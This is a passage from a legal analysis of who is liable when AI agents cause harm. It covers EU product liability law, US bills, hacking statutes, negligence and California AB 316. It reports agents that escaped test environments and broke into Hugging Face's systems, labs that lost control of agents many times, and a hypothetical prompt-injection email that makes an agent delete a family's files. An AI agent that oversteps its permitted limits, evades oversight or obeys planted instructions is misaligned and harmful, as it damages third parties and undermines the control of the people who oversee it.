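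Courts have traditionally judged a product as it was when the manufacturer sold it. This makes strict liability difficult to apply to an agent, which may cause damage months later with commands that did not exist at the time of sale.

### Why software was a poor fit

Strict product liability developed around factory-made goods. The Supreme Court of California adopted it in 1963, in a case about a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head, and the European Community followed with a directive in 1985. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can find dangers more easily than its customers can, and can spread the cost of accidents through its prices.

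Product liability generally does not cover services, and companies often run software on their own servers as a service. Software is also not a physical object, and according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing American theory was that it is not a product. Much software also delivers information, and American and European judges have refused to treat ideas and advice as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a US appeals court rejected a claim that the ideas in violent games, films and websites were products that had led a boy to kill. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that incorrect advice in a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

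An agent can delete a file without anyone reading the command first, whereas a newspaper's advice to apply horseradish has no effect until a reader decides to follow it.

### What the new European Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and lists software as a product. Its recitals, which guide courts in reading the articles, appear in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024). According to the recitals, software is a product whether it is on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information is still not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software".

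The recitals describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution". That description fits an agent that runs its own commands better than a model that only returns text for somebody else's program to run, as with LameHug. The developer of such a model could argue that it only supplied information.

The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. (A correction in May changed the date from December 9.) Older products, which would include the agents behind the attacks of 2025 and 2026, stay under the 1985 directive. But under a recital, a product counts as newly supplied when an update or continuous learning modifies it substantially, for example by creating a hazard that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. An agent released in 2025 could arguably come under the new rules after such a modification.

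Member states have until December 9 to write the Directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, including Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia, which were expected to finish in the fall. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

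A *manufacturer* is anyone who develops a product, including for their own use, or who sells somebody else's product under their own name. A company that builds an agent on another company's model is therefore a manufacturer. The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if the model made the agent defective and the agent's maker had agreed to include it. Many agents let the customer choose the model, but under the recitals, an agent's maker does not consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one or by recommending certain brands. A customer who connects an obscure model may therefore have no claim against the agent's maker for that model's faults. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer.

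The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on an open repository is not commercial by itself. Supplying it is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or receives personal data in return and uses that data for more than improving the software. The exemption clearly protects a volunteer who publishes a security tool. It may not protect a company that gives away a model's weights, because the company may do so to attract customers to its paid services, and lawyers may disagree about whether weights without training data are open-source software. If a business builds a volunteer's free component into a commercial agent, the business is liable for the component's defects instead of the volunteer.

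### How a court decides that a product is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by warning of every conceivable danger in its terms of use. A court must consider all the circumstances, including several listed in the Directive that matter for agents.

One circumstance is the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. Many agents do not learn in this sense, because their model's weights stay the same and new behavior comes from a new combination of task, tools and data. The recital on this point is broader and would keep a manufacturer liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behavior causes harm. Since the list of circumstances is open, a claimant should not have to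 prove that the agent learned anything after release. The maker of a model with fixed weights also has a weaker excuse, because whatever made the model likely to misbehave was already there on the day of sale.

The court also considers reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals give the examples of misuse by children and by a machine operator who loses concentration. Their discussion of malfunctions limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Breaking into a bank is predictable but not lawful, so a developer whose agent helps a criminal do it has a good argument that this help does not make the agent defective under the Directive.

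Cybersecurity is a separate factor under the Directive. A product can be defective because it is easy to attack, and the maker's liability is not reduced if a criminal exploits that weakness. A family whose agent is hijacked can therefore point to the weakness that let the criminal in, but a family attacked by a criminal's own agent has to explain why an agent that obeyed its user was unsafe.

### Getting the evidence

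An injured person may not know why an agent acted as it did and may be unable to reproduce the behavior. The Directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which for an agent might mean its logs, safety tests and reports of earlier incidents. The court can require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective.

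Under the Directive, a court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals apply this to a product that lacks legally required logging. This removes some of the advantage a company would gain from keeping poor records, since a company without logs has none to disclose.

A court will also presume a defect when an "obvious malfunction" during ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that erases a disk after its owner asked it to rename some files probably also qualifies. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if it typically causes damage of that kind.

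A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show excessive difficulty. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this presumption easier to obtain, and Reed Smith thinks this could conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the owner ordered the deletion.

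### Defences when the maker still controls the product

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, for example because somebody damaged a toaster after buying it. AI companies could use this defence by blaming a later update, so the Directive removes it where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing security update or a connected service within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else.

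The provider of a hosted agent can change it every day, so it cannot insist that the comparison be made as of the date of the first sale. The developer of an open-weights model can publish a better version but cannot replace copies already downloaded. A company that gives up control in this way may have stronger defences than one that keeps control and monitors its product, even though the second arrangement is usually safer.

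The *development risk* defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. The period for judging this also lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A company that sells a hosted agent now will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known that agents sometimes break into other systems. The defence doesn't cover a defect that experts know about but cannot fix, because the only test is whether the defect was discoverable. States may depart from this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it entirely.

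Manufacturers also cannot limit their liability by contract. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by neglecting to install a security update.

### American tests for a defective design

American states use two main tests for design defects. Under the *consumer-expectation* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The *risk-utility* test compares the design's dangers with its benefits and with the cost of making it safer. Many states require the claimant to prove a *reasonable alternative design*, a practical change that would have reduced the danger. California lets claimants use either test. Under its risk-utility test, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must justify the design.

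The consumer expectations test works well for obvious failures, because anyone can say that an agent should not erase a disk while renaming files. It is less helpful for deciding how many disguised hacking requests a model should refuse, because ordinary users don't know how many to expect.

According to the National Law Review, developers may argue that the usual alternative-design analysis fails because no specific, identifiable piece of programming produces a given output. An engineer cannot point to the line in a model that deleted the photographs the way they could show a jury where a guard belongs on a saw. This is a serious obstacle if the claimant has to identify a fault inside the model, but a much smaller one if the claimant proposes a change to the system around it, such as asking the owner to confirm before the agent deletes anything permanently.

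### Garcia and the later cases

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to AI characters, after her son killed himself. The company argued that it provided a service, not a product. In May 2025 a federal district court in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas and expressions in it. The mother's complaint about the characters' sexual remarks concerned expression. Her complaints about design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content.

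Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents the ruling as a rejection of the argument that software can never be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. They differ mostly on how much weight to give a ruling made so early in a case. The judge assumed that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties settled before she had to prove them. Eric Goldman warned in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that such interim victories might give plaintiffs false hope.

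Later cases have not settled whether such software is a product. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on the consumer-expectation test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In April a federal judge let another ChatGPT suit continue, but The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a dispute about a parallel case in state court, not about whether ChatGPT is a product. A California jury's March verdict against Meta and YouTube does not answer the question either, because it rested on negligence, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains.

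In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Even if OpenAI wins, the second argument would be less useful to a company defending an agent. The shooting suits concern a person who allegedly received information and then acted on it, whereas an agent that deletes a family's files takes the harmful action itself. Under the distinction in *Garcia*, the family's complaint would be about what the software did and which safeguards it lacked, and the company would have trouble calling the deletion an idea or an expression.

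### The AI LEAD Act

The US Congress could classify AI systems as products by statute, as the *AI LEAD Act* proposes. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it with the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and it faces the same deadline as Hawley's later bill on agents.

The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. It would also impose strict liability for a product that is defective and unreasonably dangerous, including when somebody misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Unlike the European recitals, the bill does not limit foreseeable misuse to lawful behavior, so a victim could argue that a developer should have foreseen hacking.

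The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that a hacking skill falls outside the design merely because nobody planned it. The drafting is awkward, though, because the same definition begins by limiting design to "intended or known" characteristics, and a behavior can hardly be both known and unexpected. Courts would also judge the product as of the time of sale or distribution, since the bill has no rule like the European one for products that the maker still controls. They would have to decide whether a company distributes a hosted agent once or each time somebody uses it.

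A claimant alleging a design defect would have to prove a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". The bill states this requirement for claims of careless design but not for strict liability, so lawyers would probably argue over whether it applies there too.

The bill covers more kinds of harm than the Directive, including financial and reputational injury. Its headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a person includes companies. But the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so a hacked business might be unable to sue for losses the bill recognizes. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* points out that the bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm occurred earlier,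 which could cover the intrusions of 2026 but raises questions of fairness.

### What exactly is defective

When an agent causes harm, the defect could be the harmful output, the model's ability to produce it, or a safeguard too weak to stop it. Which of these counts as the defect affects what a claimant has to prove and what a developer would have to change.

The output is better understood as evidence of a defect than as the defect itself, much as broken glass is evidence that something was wrong with the bottle. The European presumption for obvious malfunctions uses output this way. The output is the easiest possible defect to identify, since a log may contain the command that erased the files. But nobody designed that command, so the only alternative to it is a different command, and a manufacturer cannot list in advance every command an agent should avoid. Deleting files is also harmless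 when the owner wants it.

If the defect is the ability, the alternative design is a model that cannot write exploits or an agent that cannot delete files. This would usually go too far for a general-purpose agent, because a programmer needs an assistant that can delete files, and hacking skill is hard to separate from skill at fixing bugs. The argument is much stronger for a product with a narrow job. A shopping assistant has no need for a command line, so a company that gives it one has added a danger with little benefit, and the alternative design is to leave the command line out.

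A weak safeguard is usually the most workable candidate for the defect, because the alternative designs are specific. The agent could ask before doing anything irreversible, keep passwords where the model cannot read them, or stop when a monitor detects an attack. Experts can test an agent many times with and without each safeguard, so it matters less that a single output is hard to reproduce. OpenAI ran this kind of comparison on ChatGPT's normal instructions and software after the Hugging Face attack.

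A court would have to weigh a safeguard's drawbacks, such as the harmless requests that Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked. Under the Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version came later. A victim could still use a later safeguard to show what was possible, but would also have to show why people were entitled to expect that protection earlier.

Judging safeguards by what was reasonable risks turning strict liability back into a question about the company's care. Much American design-defect law already comes close to this. The court still evaluates the agent, however, so a company with a diligent safety team would be liable if its agent was not safe enough.

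### The same attack on a household and a company

Suppose a family in a country that has adopted the Directive buys an agent in 2027 to organize its computer and pay its bills. A criminal sends an email with hidden instructions. The agent reads the email and follows the instructions, deleting the family's photographs and the stored keys the family uses to access its bank account.

The family would argue that the agent was defective because a stranger could direct it by email and because it deleted files permanently without asking. The criminal's part in the attack does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer might reply that no known method stops every hidden instruction. That is relevant to how much safety people may expect, but it does not explain why the agent didn't ask for confirmation.

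If the family proves the defect, it can get compensation for the photographs, including the cost of restoring them, because the Directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. If the family can restore them for free from a backup, it may have no material loss, and national law determines whether it can get compensation for the sentimental loss. The erased bank keys are also data, but if the bank replaces them for free, there is little to compensate.

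If the criminal also empties the account, the theft is a purely financial loss, which the Directive does not cover by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with a warning from the American bank JPMorgan Chase on October 13 that customers who entrust their credentials to an agent will bear such losses. The Directive does cover material losses that result from the destruction of data, so if the agent erased the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the family could argue that the value of the coins was such a loss. They would have a much weaker claim if the agent sent the key to a thief, because they would lose the same coins without any data being destroyed.

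Now suppose a company uses the same agent and receives the same email. It loses its product photographs and cannot pay its suppliers for a week.

| Loss | Household | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted photographs | Covered if nobody used them for work | Outside the Directive |
| Damage to a computer other than the defective product | Covered unless the computer was only for work | Outside the Directive |
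| Erased bank keys | Cost of restoring them | Outside the Directive |
| Stolen money | Not covered by itself | Outside the Directive |
| Leaked private information | Left to data protection law | Outside the Directive |
| Psychological injury | Covered if medically recognized | An affected employee may claim, but the company cannot |

The company gets nothing under the Directive, which compensates only natural persons. The Directive also excludes professional data and property used exclusively for work. A freelance photographer who lost the same pictures would therefore get nothing for them either, because they are professional data. The Directive treats mixed use more strictly for data than for objects. It covers a laptop used for both work and family life, but not a photograph used for both. According to the recitals, the rule on data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

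Strict liability in Europe gives organizations no claim for their own losses, however defective the agent that caused them. A reasonable argument for this exclusion is that companies can buy insurance and negotiate contracts more easily than families can. But it would have applied to the victims of the best-documented attacks, including Hugging Face and the targets of the Claude Code campaign.

### Malware, directed attacks and testing agents

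A household hit by prompt-only malware would have little reason to sue the malware's author under product liability, since the author did the harm on purpose and is already liable under ordinary law. The useful defendant would be the model's developer. A claim against the developer is weak if the model supplied only commands an administrator might type, as in LameHug, because refusing them would make the model less useful without making it much safer. If the model has open weights, the exemption for non-commercial software may also apply.

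If a criminal uses an agent to attack a household, the family would have to argue that the provider's safeguards were too weak. It could show that the agent complied after the criminal made a plainly false claim that the attack was authorized testing, or that the provider ignored a long attack run from its own servers. The European limit on unlawful use makes such a claim uncertain, but a court considering all the circumstances might still find that the public expects a hosted agent to refuse obvious attacks.

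Strict liability suits an intrusion that nobody directed better, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish a harmless task has plainly not behaved as people are entitled to expect. The victim can claim without having bought the agent. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are poor examples, however, because they happened during the companies' own tests. A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI could probably use that defence for its unreleased research model.

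Companies are the main users of security-testing agents, so the Directive usually does not cover damage to a customer's or supplier's systems. It would cover the loss if an agent went outside its agreed targets and destroyed private files on an employee's home computer. The agent's ability to attack could hardly be the defect, because attacking is its purpose. The employee would have to argue that the product was defective because it did not confine the agent to the agreed targets, and that the alternative design was a technical barrier instead of a written instruction.

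### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier for people and companies to prove, including claims for kinds of damage that the product rules exclude. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The hacked company still could not have relied on strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

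The 2026 intrusions revived the argument. In a European Parliament debate in October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants an act that covers testing and development, which would address the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic more directly than the Directive does. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes harm during testing as part of the debate. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. That law sets safety duties and penalties for AI companies, but it does not give a hacked business a right to compensation.

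## Responsibility: dividing it among developer, deployer and user

A company hacked by an AI agent gets no compensation under Europe's product liability rules, and a criminal case against anyone is weak if no person intended the break-in. The company can still sue under other laws, but it first has to choose a defendant, which can be difficult when one business trained the model, another built the agent and a third deployed it. Hugging Face had an easy choice after the July 2026 intrusion because OpenAI had done all three. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, nevertheless has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

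### What each party can foresee, prevent and prove

The *developer* trains a model, the *deployer* puts a system built on it into operation, and the *user* gives that system tasks. Other companies may publish the model's weights, run the model on their servers or write the agent software around it.

| Party | What it can foresee | What it can prevent | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's abilities and bad habits, but rarely a particular attack | Escapes from its own tests, and misuse it detects on its own service | Test results, and logs of hosted use |
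| Publisher of open weights | What the model can do on release day | Only the release itself | What it tested before release |
| Host | Suspicious traffic and repeated complaints | Continued use of its servers | Account records, and sometimes prompts |
| Maker of agent software | What the agent can do with the tools it has | Irreversible actions without approval | Design records, and sometimes logs |
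| Deployer | Which systems and passwords the agent can reach | Excessive permissions | Settings, approvals and activity logs |
| User | The likely results of the task | A reckless or criminal instruction | What they asked for |
| Victim | Common kinds of attack | Some break-ins, through ordinary security | What happened on its own systems, and what it cost |

Knowledge of the danger is often split between companies. A developer may know from its tests that a model will use any password it finds, but not know that a customer has left a supplier's password in a shared folder. The customer knows about the folder but has not seen the tests.

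The victim usually knows the least about why the attack happened. Hugging Face could study its own servers, but OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI to release those records and make a commitment worth $100 million. Even a state with subpoena powers has had trouble getting information. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company that sues can demand documents from the defendant, but often only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

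### Suing under the hacking statutes

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA, reprinted in *§ 7.06 Civil Liability Under the CFAA*, lets a person who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator. The claimant must show one of five listed kinds of harm, which for a business is usually a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The others include physical injury, a threat to public health and damage to certain government computers. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because a service was down.

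Hugging Face could probably reach $5,000 in losses from its investigation alone, but the owners of the fifteen systems that installed Claude's malicious package might not. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* that Anthropic believes security vendors ran all fifteen as sandboxes. If so, the package may have cost them very little.

A claimant who relies only on the $5,000 loss can recover only economic damages. The claimant must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until July 2028.

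Section 1030(g) also bars anyone from suing under it for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A bank robbed by a criminal's agent therefore cannot use the CFAA to sue the agent's developer for careless design. The bar applies only to claims under that subsection, so the bank can still bring a negligence claim under state law.

The civil action requires a violation of the statute, including its mental element. A claimant has to prove only that intent is more likely than not, which helps when the evidence is doubtful but does little when nobody intended the access.

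California's computer crime statute, Penal Code section 502, is somewhat easier to use. It has no $5,000 minimum and covers anyone who *knowingly* accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) accused OpenAI of violating it. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in willful blindness. LASST points to the disabled safeguards and to tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. Those facts show that the staff took a risk, but LASST still has to connect that risk to knowledge of the access.

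After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the nonprofit LASST sued OpenAI. LASST had not been hacked itself, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes LASST's argument that it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. The argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss if the organization was responding to a threat to its mission and not just preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

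Bonta's suit uses the same law and adds a claim of public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the violations and return money it obtained improperly. Four other organizations sued five AI developers in November and asked only for an injunction (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). None of these suits would compensate Hugging Face for its investigation or repairs.

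### Negligence toward a stranger

A claimant suing in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant intended the harm.

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person, even if the victim is not a customer. But the Supreme Court of California confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a person who did not create a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it unless there is a special relationship. OpenAI created the danger to Hugging Face by running the agents. A provider whose customer attacks somebody will argue that the customer created the danger.

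**Foreseeability.** A defendant must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not necessarily the exact sequence of events. Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called its models' behavior "unexpected" and "unprecedented", as Tucker reports. Both could be accurate, because an unprecedented attack can still follow weeks of warnings. Anthropic has a better argument that its April incidents were unforeseeable, because they happened before any of these disclosures.

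After July, no large developer could plausibly say it had never considered an escape from a hacking test. Independent Tribune notes that foreseeability will become easier to argue if such incidents become more common. A company's private experience also bears on what it could have foreseen. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Unlike a rival, OpenAI could not say it was unaware of the others.

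**Breach.** Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a monitor costs $50,000 and would prevent a 1 percent chance of a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000, so a company that doesn't buy the monitor is careless under this test. Judges and juries rarely have figures this exact. In OpenAI's case, the burden looks small because the company already used a similar monitor in other work.

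A developer might reply that its competitors tested models in much the same way. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on prompts to restrain them. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugboats had none.

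**Causation.** The victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, which requires evidence about what a missing safeguard would have done. The defendant can argue that someone else's conduct was the real legal cause.

### When a criminal uses the agent

A criminal's deliberate act can end an earlier party's responsibility, but it usually does not if the earlier party's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime.

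Two California cases illustrate the difference. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a driver left the key in a parked car, and a thief took the car and injured someone. The court refused to hold the driver responsible for the thief's bad driving. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), contractors left a bulldozer unlocked on a hilltop, and drunken men started it and could not stop it. The same court held that the contractors could be liable, because a bulldozer attracts curious people who cannot control it, and it can do enormous damage.

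An ordinary shopping assistant is more like the car. An agent with strong hacking skills and few safeguards is more like the bulldozer, but its vendor sold it for lawful work instead of leaving it unattended. Vendors would prefer a comparison with *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court thought the makers were too remote from the crimes and the group of possible claimants was too large.

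The gun comparison suits a downloaded agent better than a hosted one. A gun maker cannot see who is about to fire, but the provider of a hosted agent may be able to see an attack under way and suspend the account. A provider that saw no signs of an attack has a good argument that it owed the victim no duty, but that argument is much weaker if it saw the attack and kept serving the customer.

OpenAI is making a related defence in Florida, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 university shooting planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if the court agrees, a provider has more direct evidence of wrongdoing when its agent spends hours inside a stranger's network than it has from many conversations.

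### Purely financial loss

In negligence cases, courts are reluctant to compensate people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak forced residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood for months, and local businesses lost customers. The Supreme Court of California refused to let the businesses recover those losses in negligence. It feared there would be no sensible place to limit liability, since the businesses' own suppliers and employees had lost money too.

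An agent that breaks into a company's systems may copy files without damaging anything in the usual sense, but the company still pays investigators, replaces passwords and loses customers. If the agent corrupts or deletes data, the company could argue that it has damaged property. American courts disagree about whether such losses count as property damage, mostly in insurance disputes. A federal judge in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that lost programming and lost use of computers could be physical damage, whereas the appeals court in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) held that data and software were not tangible property.

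The court's fear of endless claims applies less to the company whose servers the agent entered, because there is only one such company, it can document its expenses, and its claim does not depend on somebody else's injury. Its customers, who may have lost sales while the service was down, are much more like the shops in the gas case. A court could reasonably treat the company and its customers differently, but no court appears to have done so for an AI agent.

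If a careless developer's agent copies a company's files and breaks nothing, the company may get no compensation under either the hacking statutes or negligence law. The hacking statutes cover the company's investigation costs but require intent or knowledge. Carelessness is enough for a negligence claim, but negligence law may not cover those costs.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. If this doctrine applied to AI agents, Hugging Face would not have to show what OpenAI did wrong.

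Vicarious liability is attractive because it can hold an employer liable even when an employee disobeys. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock, which flooded and partly sank. The sailor was doing nothing useful for the government, but the court held the government liable because it considered such misbehavior a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. Breaking out of a test environment to find the answers is likewise a characteristic risk of giving capable AI agents hard problems.

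But the rule has the same problem as its criminal counterpart, because American agency law does not recognize a computer program as an agent. A court would first have to decide what it means for software to be careless, and it would also have to decide who the employer is. OpenAI is the only candidate in the Hugging Face case, but when a provider supplies an AI agent to a customer, the agent follows instructions from both, and either could be the employer.

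### Keeping a tiger

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger's owner who fails to lock the cage. He told Tucker that the owner is responsible for the missing lock even if they meant no harm, though he wasn't sure the comparison fully fits AI models.

Nelson's version describes negligence. The law on wild animals such as tigers is stricter, because the owner is liable for the physical harm the animal does even if it was securely locked up. A similar rule covers *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

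AI agents in general fail the second requirement because huge numbers of people use them. A claimant could define the activity more narrowly, as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, which few companies do. But the claimant would still have to show that the danger remains even with reasonable care. OpenAI's finding that a monitor would have raised an alarm before the break-in suggests that care would have helped a great deal. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court similarly refused to apply strict liability to a chemical spill from a railroad car because care could have prevented it.

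Requiring physical harm is another obstacle, because most of the 2026 victims were not physically harmed. Unlike a tiger, which does little useful work, the same hacking skill can also help a company repair its software.

The law on dogs may be a better comparison. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner becomes strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog is unusually dangerous. A developer that runs a model again after it has broken out of a test is in much the same position as an owner who knows. Applying this rule would spare developers strict liability for a first incident that surprised them, but it would also give them a reason not to investigate how dangerous their models are.

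### What AB 316 changes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the claimant.

The definition of AI easily covers agents, since it includes systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. The wording covers developers, companies that fine-tune a model, deployers and ordinary users, so none of them can blame the agent. A website that only stores a model for download might argue that it did not develop, modify or use the model.

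The statute preserves every other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". A defendant may also present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault, such as a victim with poor security. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that the bill would exclude any evidence about an AI system's behavior, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

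OpenAI could therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted what its agents did, but not that their decisions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. In practice, lawyers may present much the same evidence for either purpose, and a judge will have to tell the jury how it may use that evidence.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. It cited Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Because the defence is already weak, AB 316 mostly keeps it from becoming stronger as agents grow more independent.

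The statute does not create a new claim or lower the standard of proof. LASST cites it against OpenAI, but it does not establish the knowledge that section 502 requires. Because it is a state law, it does not govern federal CFAA claims. Congress could override it with a national rule. Tucker reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed.

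### Contracts and insurance

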